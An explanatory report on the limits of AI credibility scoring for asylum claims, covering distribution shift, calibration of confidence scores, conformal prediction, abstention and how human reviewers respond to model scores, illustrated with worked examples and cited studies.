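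Something similar might work for rare asylum claims if the developer could tell which groups resemble each other. The Swiss authorities had assigned people to cantons almost at random, so people in small cantons were much like those elsewhere, but the hairdresser may have far less in common with the dockworkers. The Swiss researchers could also observe who found a job, whereas an asylum office seldom learns whose account was true.

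### Retraining

Retraining on recent cases works well when there are enough of them. After Ovcharov trained the two XLM-R models on all three periods in chronological order, their scores on invasion-period rulings rose by 16.5 and 19.0 points, to about 60. Models trained only on that period also scored about 60, so nearly all the improvement came from the new rulings. The training data included 120,000 of these rulings, whereas an asylum office might handle a few dozen conversion claims in a year.

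New labels also arrive slowly. Katsikouli and colleagues put the average processing time in Denmark at 10 to 12 months for a first decision and 14 to 18 months at the appeal stage. At that pace, someone who applied on the day Kabul fell would have had a first decision in the summer of 2022 and an appeal decision no earlier than August 2023. The office would have decided some older Afghan claims sooner, but it would still have had few reliable labels just after the city fell, when it most needed them.

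*Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) examines reducing such delays in refugee placement by predicting an early outcome instead of the long-term one. For instance, employment after a few months could stand in for employment years later. A credibility assessment has no obvious early outcome of this kind, since a first decision is another official's opinion.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares new files with old ones and warns the office when they differ. It needs no labels to detect a new nationality or an increase in files without passports. However, it can't detect pure concept shift, in which the files look the same but the right answer has changed.

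Small numbers also make alarms unreliable. Suppose an office receives 50 files a month, of which 2% usually concern conversions, and an alarm sounds when at least three such files arrive in a month. Chance alone would set it off in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. If conversions tripled to 6% of files, the alarm would still fail to sound in about 42% of months. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a related weakness in medical imaging, where alarms that measure how far a new image is from the training data can miss subtle changes that reduce accuracy.

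An office can learn of an event like the fall of Kabul from the news, without a statistical alarm. It can assign someone to follow the news and suspend a model the same day for all files from an affected country. This works less well for changes that make no headlines, such as a new police chief in the printer's city who stops arresting union members.

### Retrieving current country information

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to an LLM along with the case file. It can use a new country report on the day it is published, without labelled cases, so it seems to suit sudden changes better than retraining does. Retrieval does not update a model like the three-feature one, which cannot read reports.

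A model can misjudge an old case if it retrieves a version of the law that took effect later. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) found in *NitiBench+* that about half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite a law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, a court refused to award a dead woman's social security benefit to her sister. The law changed in 2015 to include siblings, and a model given the current text wrongly concluded that the court should have awarded her the benefit.

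The researchers tested 13 models and scored their answers from 0 to 10. Replacing the law in force at the time with a later amended version lowered scores by 0.25 points on average. The loss was 0.45 points where the rule had changed and zero where only the wording had. Scores fell by 0.79 points for repealed laws, where the current text had no provision to cite. Giving models a tool to search the law in force on the decision date recovered part of the loss, but only for those that used it.

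An asylum official needs to know what the police were doing in March of that year to judge whether the printer's account is credible, and what they are doing now to judge his future risk. A system that always retrieves the latest report might find one written after the government fell that describes unions operating freely, and so treat his account of the arrest as implausible.

Country information is also much less precise than Thai law, which has exact texts and dates. A country report may appear months after the events it describes, and two reports may disagree. When Assad fell in December 2024, the newest detailed reports on Syria still described the country under his rule. Small groups may not appear in any report. If the latest report on the hairdresser's country does not mention converts to her church, the system has another blank, and an LLM may fill it with what usually happens to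 converts elsewhere.

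## What a confidence score measures

A classifier gives a confidence score with its answer, even when the country concerned has changed since training. The score is supposed to be the probability that the answer is right. The three-feature model gives the printer's file a probability of 0.69 for "account rejected", so its answer is "rejected" with 69% confidence. If his form had matched his interview, that probability would have been 0.31, and the answer would have been "accepted", also with 69% confidence.

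### Where the number comes from

In most classifiers the number is a normalised output. A neural network computes a raw value *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns these values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The confidence score is the largest of the softmax outputs. With two classes, softmax reduces to the formula used for the printer. The outputs look like probabilities because they add up to 1, but they are calculated without checking how often the classifier is right.

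An LLM does the same calculation for every word or part of a word that it might write next. If an office asks for a one-word verdict, a developer can compare the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works badly when the model reasons in writing first. Once the model has written that the account should be rejected, "reject" is almost certain to follow.

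A confidence score can also come from agreement among repeated answers. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, ran each document through a model five times, took the most common value as the answer, and used the share of matching answers as one measure of confidence. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the printer's transcript contains an interpreter's mistake, all five readings may repeat the same wrong date.

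An office can also ask the LLM to state its confidence, and the model generates a number as part of its text. Michael and colleagues tested 11 LLMs from 2024 and 2025. On one set of questions, the models not marketed as reasoning models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, much as people round their guesses.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's word probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a vendor who reports "95% confidence" should explain which number that is. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that word probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from what the model learned. That advantage may not appear in practice. When Michael and colleagues compared the two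 measures in GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was often slightly more reliable, although the problem with written reasoning affected the comparison.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level:

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Of 100 answers given at 80%, about 80 should be right. To check this, an analyst sorts test answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the proportion of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

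ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total, acc_m is the proportion right and conf_m is the average confidence. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 files.

| Confidence | Files | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

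The ECE is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 7, or 5.7 percentage points.

An answer counts as "right" in this calculation if it matches the label. If the labels are past decisions, even a perfectly calibrated "rejected, 90%" is the probability that officials would reject the case, not the probability that the account is false.

A calibrated system can also be useless. Suppose officials reject 60% of claims and a program outputs "rejected, 60%" for every file. Its ECE is zero, but it does not distinguish between applicants. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The program would have a Brier score of 0.24, while one that predicted every decision correctly and with certainty would score 0.

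### Right on average, wrong for a group

Suppose a system gives 1,000 files the same confidence of 90%. Of these, 950 contain common kinds of claim and 50 contain rare ones.

| Files | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common claims | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Rare claims | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The ECE is zero because confidence and accuracy are both 90% overall. But if the hairdresser's conversion claim is one of the 50 rare claims, the classifier's answer on her file is little better than a coin toss. An analyst who checked the groups separately would find a gap between confidence and accuracy of 2 points for common claims and 38 for rare ones.

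The average is also correct for only one mix of files. If rare claims rose to 150 in every 1,000 and the same model remained as accurate in each group, it would be right on 860 of every 1,000 files. Its scores would be 4 percentage points too high on average.

### Ambiguous files and unfamiliar ones

A system can be right to be uncertain about the printer, because the cropped warrant and the two dates in his file fit both a true account and a false one. More training files would not resolve the ambiguity, though the original warrant might. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric.

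The hairdresser's file may be clear to an official who knows her church, but the model has had few such files to learn from, so its weights for them are partly guesswork. More training examples would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Another letter from her pastor might not, because the model may not have learned to interpret that either.

If both files score 0.55, a reviewer cannot tell from the number whether to ask for more evidence or to disregard the software. An unfamiliar file can also score 0.95, which gives the reviewer no warning.

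Developers can distinguish ambiguous files from unfamiliar ones with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. If five models all give the printer 0.55, the matching scores suggest that his file is ambiguous. If they give the hairdresser 0.95, 0.85, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20, the average is again 0.55, but the spread suggests that her file is unfamiliar. This method can fail because models trained on the same mistaken decisions may all make the same mistake.

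### Earlier findings on neural networks

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to overconfidence. It compared a small network design from 1998 with a 110-layer one on pictures in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the smaller one. For networks that sorted documents, the ECE was 8.0% on one collection of news articles and 0.9% on another.

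One explanation for overconfidence is that training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability. Once the model classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. Its confidence then also rises on new examples, where it makes more mistakes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other studies corroborated some of these findings.

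A classifier can also be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU networks, a very common type, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the confidence as close to 100% as one likes. This happens because such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. As the input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the classes' scores keeps growing.

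The three-feature model behaves in the same way. For a file with ten discrepancies, no passport and no medical letter, *z* is 7.8 and the score is 99.96%, even if no training file had more than three discrepancies. The discrepancies might come from an unusual calendar and a careless interpreter, but the model still adds the same amount to *z* for each one.

Hein and colleagues also measured the effect in a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 99% on new digits and 82% on letters, for which every possible answer was wrong. Extra training on random noise cut its confidence on similar noise from 46% to 10%, but its confidence on letters only fell to 75%. Letters are the better comparison for case files, since a rare claim looks much like a common one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)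 proves that adding a "none of these" class can prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs very far from the training data, but the hairdresser's file is probably not far enough away for this to help.

Ovadia and colleagues tested milder changes. They distorted pictures by increasing amounts, randomly replaced entries in records of advertisement clicks, and trained a model on posts about ten discussion topics before testing it on posts about ten others. As the data moved further from the training set, calibration and accuracy both got worse for every method they tried. Ensembles performed best overall, and five models gave most of the benefit. The changes to the pictures and click records were artificial, so the experiments do not show how much calibration an asylum model would lose after a change of government.

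### LLM confidence in recent tests

In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models tended to be overconfident on logic questions from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

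To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little, which suggests that they will be overconfident about rare claims if those are also the hard ones.

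The five reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the other six. Newer models may do better still, but improvement isn't guaranteed. *Position* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, made calibration worse.

Researchers can look up the answers to questions about science and life expectancy. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that results from such questions carry over imperfectly to subjective labels, and a credibility rating is closer to a subjective label. Calibration is worse when LLMs evaluate the quality of other models' answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o's confidence clustered between 90% and 100%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on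 how the researchers obtained the confidence score. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judging answers differs from judging testimony.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asked which of several statements described what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, he replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, still chose one of the statements in 67.1% of these items. The main test did not ask it for a confidence score, but Demir cites a study of another 2026 model, Jev, whose confidence could stay high even when it had received no information relevant to the answer. Checking only low-confidence answers would miss such errors.

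*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) proposes measuring this danger as the proportion of all cases in which the model is wrong but rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. This measure is cruder than ECE but arguably more useful to an office, because it counts the mistakes the office would miss if it checked only the cases where the model was unsure.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that, in software that copies fields from documents, the model's stated confidence separated right values from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.692, where 0.5 is chance. Many errors come from unreadable originals or faulty character recognition, which may not make the model's wording any less fluent. If a blurred 3 on the printer's warrant reached an LLM as an 8, "8 May" would be a normal date and nothing in it would suggest an error. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a related fault in models that take images,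 which can give confident answers based on familiar patterns of language without using the picture. A developer can test for this by blanking the image and checking whether the confidence falls.

Offices that want to keep files on their own computers may choose a small model, whose stated confidence can be nearly meaningless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

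### Recalibration, overall and by group

The simplest remedy is to adjust the scores after training. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides every *z* by one number *T* before the softmax. Developers choose *T* using labelled files that the model was not trained on. With *T* = 2, the printer's *z* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and his score from 0.69 to 0.60. The most probable class, and therefore the classifier's answer, stays the same. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On the worse of the two news collections, it reduced the ECE only from 8.0% to 4.1%.

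Temperature scaling assumes that new files resemble the ones used to choose *T*. On Ovadia and colleagues' altered click records, it gave a worse Brier score than the unscaled model. It also cannot correct the 1,000 files that all scored 90%, because their average score is already right and any *T* would change the scores for common and rare claims by the same amount.

Demir's results show that a well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. He trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to match the probabilities of another model. Its ECE dropped from 0.504 to 0.025, which means its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it was right on only 63.8% of items and still chose a statement in 31.2% of those where none was correct.

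A developer could instead calibrate each group separately, so that common claims score 92% and rare ones 52%. The model would still be wrong on 24 of the 50 rare files, but the reviewer would have a warning. Fifty files give only a rough estimate, and the true accuracy for rare claims could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%. The developer also has to know which groups to calibrate. The hairdresser is a convert, a repeat applicant and a woman from a particular country, and scores that are right for each of these groups can be wrong for people who belong to all three. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately right across a large collection of overlapping groups. It cannot help a group that nobody can define from the data, or one with almost no files.

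### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. For a classifier, a common version works like this:

1. The developer sets aside *n* labelled files that the model was not trained on and chooses an error rate α, such as 10%.
2. For each file, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A large value means that the model did badly.
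3. The developer sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff *q*.
4. For a new file, the software returns every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 files and α = 10%, *q* is the 90th value. If that value is 0.70, the software returns every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The printer's file has 0.69 for "rejected" and 0.31 for "accepted", so the software returns both, and an official has to decide.

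The guarantee is that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, as long as the new file comes from the same source as the files set aside. A bad model returns both labels more often. But the guarantee, known as marginal coverage, is an average over all files. In the example of 1,000 files, it would be met even if the sets contained the right label for 92% of common claims but only 52% of rare ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) makes the same point about subgroups of patients. If the labels are officials' decisions, "correct" again means matching the official's decision.

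The hairdresser would want a guarantee for files exactly like hers:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every file *x*

No useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If no exact file ever recurs, the office has no past results for a file identical to hers. Results from similar files help only if similar files tend to have the same answer. Without that assumption, a method must allow for the possibility that her file is an exception. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the method would then have to include each possible label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − α. At α = 10%, it would include "accepted" at least 90% of the time and "rejected" at least 90% of the time, for every file.

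Researchers have therefore pursued weaker guarantees, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes. One option is to run the procedure separately for each known group, so that conversion claims get their own 90% guarantee. At that level, the procedure needs at least nine labelled files in the group, because with fewer the position in step 3 exceeds *n* and the software has to return every label. Even with nine, the cutoff would vary greatly depending on which files were used.

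### Abstention

An office can let the software answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and pass the other files to a person. Abstaining in this way usually raises average accuracy, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. In the 1,000-file example, no threshold would separate the rare claims from the others, because every file has the same score. Suppose instead that the scores vary and the software abstains on 190 files.

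| Files | Right before abstention | Right among files still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Common claims | 874 of 950 (92%) | 750 of 780 (96%) |
| Rare claims | 26 of 50 (52%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 760 of 810 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises, but the software now gets most of the rare claims it still answers wrong. This happens when a shortcut makes the model confident about the files it gets wrong. If the model treats lateness as a sure sign of a false claim, it will be confident about late converts and less confident about those whose files contain something in their favour.

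Jones and colleagues observed this pattern in real data. When a model classified hair colour in photographs using gender as a shortcut, its accuracy in the worst group fell as it abstained more. They also tested the task that a consistency checker performs, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

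Training for similar accuracy in every group largely solved the problem in the experiments, and abstention then helped all the groups. This kind of training requires the groups to be known.

An LLM can abstain by choosing an option such as "none of these". Demir's test measured how often models abstained, both when they should have and when they should not have. Jev and pplx-decider are decision models, a type introduced in 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

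| Model | Chose a statement when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices but also abstained on about a quarter of the items it could have answered. Demir used inexpensive models and ran the text-writing ones at low reasoning settings with a single prompt, so stronger models or other instructions might do better. Telling an LLM to abstain when it is unsure may also be unreliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stresses that a model's stated uncertainty may not match what it then does, so it is safer to apply the threshold outside the model.

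One model can be used to check another. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. Unnecessary reviews, where an item went to a person although the correct statement was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than a review, and Demir knows of no measured value for legal research. If an error counts ten times as much, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to a person. A wrongful deportation is surely worse than ten unnecessary reviews, so an asylum office using this approach might still have its officials read most of the files.

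## How reviewers respond to a confidence score

An official who reads a file with a confidence score beside it can correct the software only if she notices that the answer is doubtful, has information the software lacked, and has the time and willingness to disagree. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 files. She notices a problem in 40 of them, has the missing information for 20 of those, and overrules the software on 15. If she also overrules it on 2% of the 900 files it got right, she adds 18 mistakes, and the office has 103 errors instead of 100.

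A high confidence score may persuade a reviewer not to look closely at a file, or it may repeat evidence that she has already counted. She may also expect to have to explain overruling "rejected, 95%", but not agreeing with it. But reviewers also reject good advice, so telling them to be more sceptical does not solve the problem.

### Noticing the doubtful cases

A well-calibrated score can help people decide when to trust a model. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, paid 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 predictions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They answered first on their own, then chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model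 was right on similar people.

When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score used the model's prediction more often than those who did not. At lower levels, showing the score made little difference, except that people seemed to trust the model slightly less when its confidence was under 60%. Participants who did not see the score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

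The participants' final answers were no more accurate, however. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. The cases with low scores were difficult for people too, so they had no better answer to replace the model's. In the cases with high scores, they mostly agreed with the model already.

An LLM often gives an explanation without a score, and people find it hard to tell from the explanation whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' word probabilities,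 which participants did not see, separated them better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at recognising wrong answers. A fluent page explaining why the printer's account is doubtful could have the same effect on an official. But most participants knew little about the subjects of the questions, so an experienced official might catch more errors.

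A badly calibrated score is harder to deal with than no score, because it looks the same as a good one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They were split into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

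| Average confidence displayed | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People gained most when the AI's confidence was correct. In the group whose AI was overconfident, only 11 of the 42 people noticed, even though they had done practice tasks with it.

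In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after every practice task. This time 31 of 42 recognised the overconfidence. They accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more good advice, so their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer can know that scores are ten points too high on average without knowing which answers are wrong.

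An asylum office could not give this kind of feedback, because it seldom learns whose account was true. Its scores could also be off by much more than ten points for a rare claim like the hairdresser's. Westerling points out that the caseworkers who would have to understand the software's limits are unlikely to have a technical background.

### Information the model lacks

Some participants in the income experiment knew each person's marital status, the most useful single fact, while their version of the model did not use it. They knew about this advantage, but it did not significantly change how they used the model's predictions. One extra fact may be too little to help, especially since the model was nearly as accurate without it.

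Professionals with much more information of their own have done better. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with child-protection workers in a US county. Teams of about five people met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

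In Grimon and Mills's study, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The model used past welfare records, while the workers also had the new allegation. Their notes suggest that the score left them more time to discuss what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the model would have done alone.

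This is the best evidence here that displaying a number can improve real decisions, but the number was a risk score, not a measure of confidence in an answer. The workers also knew what information the score was based on and discussed each case as a group. An asylum official usually decides alone, and an LLM given the whole file has most of the evidence available to the official.

Experts who have information beyond a score do not always combine the two well. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people update their beliefs, describes a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. According to the paper, Agarwal's team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its prediction depended on the same information as their own.

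### Counting the same evidence twice

Researchers call this second mistake correlation neglect. Suppose another dockworker submits a forged letter saying that he belongs to the banned union, and neither the official nor the LLM that rates the file detects the forgery. Before reading the letter, the official thinks his account is as likely to be true as false. She believes such letters are three times as common with true accounts as with false ones, so her odds rise to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that his account is true.

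Suppose a reviewer thinks an account is 50% likely to be true, and then reads a supporting letter that triples the odds, bringing her to 75%. An LLM given the same letter also rates the account at 75%. If she treats that rating as independent support, she triples the odds again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. She should stay at 75%, because the rating adds no new information. If people with false accounts can buy such a letter as easily as anyone else, the letter is not evidence that the account is true, and the right figure is 50%.

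The mistake is harder to see when the evidence only partly overlaps. Let *S* be the likelihood ratio of the evidence that both have used, *H* that of the evidence only the official has, and *M* that of the evidence only the model has used. If these are otherwise independent, then

correct odds = odds before × *S* × *H* × *M*

odds after double counting = odds before × *S*² × *H* × *M*

Suppose the LLM has also read a country report that doubles the odds, and the official has no other evidence. The correct odds are 6 to 1, or 86%, but double counting gives 18 to 1, or 95%. The rating was worth consulting because it reflected the report, but the official ended up too confident.

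Double counting can also hurt honest applicants. The printer's score of 0.69 is high because of the two discrepancies between his form and his interview. An official who marks him down for the dates and then takes the score as confirmation counts the same discrepancies twice, and they may be a clerk's mistake.

When a reviewer and the software make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct decision than it seems. Suppose each is right on 80% of files. If their errors were unrelated, they would be right on 94% of the files where they agreed, but if they were always wrong on the same files, they would agree on every file and be right on only 80%.

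*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when AI advice does more harm than good to a person who double-counts evidence the AI also has. If the person and the AI share little evidence, the advice helps. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If they share most of their evidence, it is always better for one of them to decide alone.

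The last result does not justify automating asylum decisions, because an office would need to know the AI's accuracy and has no reliable labels to measure it. A more modest remedy is for the software to list the documents that affected its score. If the official then finds that the union letter is forged, she can rerun the software without it.

### Readiness to accuse

A reviewer who doubts an account still has to be willing to act on that doubt. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 2,040 people to each judge one written statement about someone's weekend plans. The judges knew that half the statements were lies. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and the writer could lose a bonus if a judge called the statement a lie.

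The researchers had trained an algorithm that was right on 67% of the statements. It gave only a verdict of "true" or "false", without a confidence score. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) notes that the judges did not know its accuracy. One group of judges had no algorithm, another received its verdict automatically, and a third could buy the verdict for 5p. The counts in the table come from applying the published percentages to the 255 lies and 255 true statements in each group.

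| Group | Lies that judges called lies | True statements that judges called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict given to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Verdict for sale | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |

Giving everyone the verdict raised accusations from 19% to 30% of judgements, and nearly all the additional accusations were correct. When people could buy the verdict instead, accusations rose about as much, but about a third of the additional ones were against people who had told the truth.

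About 31% of that group bought the verdict. When the verdict was "false", 84.9% of the buyers accused the writer, compared with 40.2% of the people who received the same verdict without asking. The buyers don't seem to have been more suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, people who asked for the verdict without receiving it accused writers only slightly more often than those who did not ask, and the difference was not statistically significant. Officials who choose when to run a credibility tool might therefore follow it more closely than officials who receive its verdict with every file.

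Some people resist accusations from a machine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements like those an insurer might receive, about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI, on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth). The researchers had made up the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

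Participants answered on the same scale. Their answers were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than a "lie" verdict, but only 5 points closer to the lying end than a "truth" verdict. The more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further participants' answers were from it.

That last finding partly reflects the scale. People whose answers always stayed near the middle would be further from extreme verdicts than from mild ones, even if they ignored the AI's confidence. And someone who answers −20 after a verdict of −45 still thinks the statement is a lie. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that people rejected good advice. The more accurate verdicts had an AUC of 0.90 on their own, but participants who saw them reached only 0.76.

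In both experiments people did worse than the algorithm, but that may not be entirely bad. Von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm labelled 47% of true statements as lies. Judges who automatically received its verdict labelled only 24% of true statements as lies, so their reluctance to accuse people roughly halved false accusations. They also missed many more lies, and which error matters more depends on the consequences of an accusation. Asylum officials may behave differently from these volunteers, since some research suggests professionals are less inclined to believe people.

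### Time and experience

A reviewer also needs time to find a mistake. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles civil courts on debt cases in which the person sued usually doesn't reply (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

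The researchers then built an LLM assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quotes the relevant passages. In a test with 66 law students and real case files, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

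The improvement came mostly from accepting more of the valid filings. Students with the assistant found 82% of the serious defects and the others found 73%, but that is a difference of one defect out of 11, too few to say much about how well people caught them. Unlike in a credibility assessment, the answers were in the file. A quoted passage can prove that the printer gave 14 March as the date of his arrest, but not that the police arrested him then.

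Law students are reasonable stand-ins for junior court staff, and the court is considering giving this work to clerks. But the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues note that staff who have reviewed hundreds of cases might use the assistant differently. With only four minutes per case, people might benefit more from the assistant, or they might have less time to check its output.

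Experiments that last an afternoon also cannot show how habits change. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

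The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Patients' death rates did not change, which is reassuring, but death rates would not reveal every missed or mistaken diagnosis. Some radiologists rejected half the AI's flags, while others rejected almost none. An asylum office that reported only the average rejection rate could overlook both kinds of reviewer.

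There is less evidence from judges at work. Grimon and Mills point out that a 2023 evaluation of a risk score in court by Kosuke Imai and colleagues covered only one judge. Experiments with online workers who guess incomes for a few cents can show that a score affects people's choices, but not how much it would affect someone who has decided asylum claims for years and has to defend those decisions on appeal.

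### Ways of presenting uncertainty

An office can present uncertainty as a number, in words, or by showing the evidence behind the answer. The table compares some of the measured effects, but the tasks and participants differed too much to rank the methods.

| What people received | Compared with | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A calibrated number (Zhang and colleagues) | No number | None found |
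| A calibrated number (Li and colleagues) | A number 10 points too high | Gain larger by 4.7 points |
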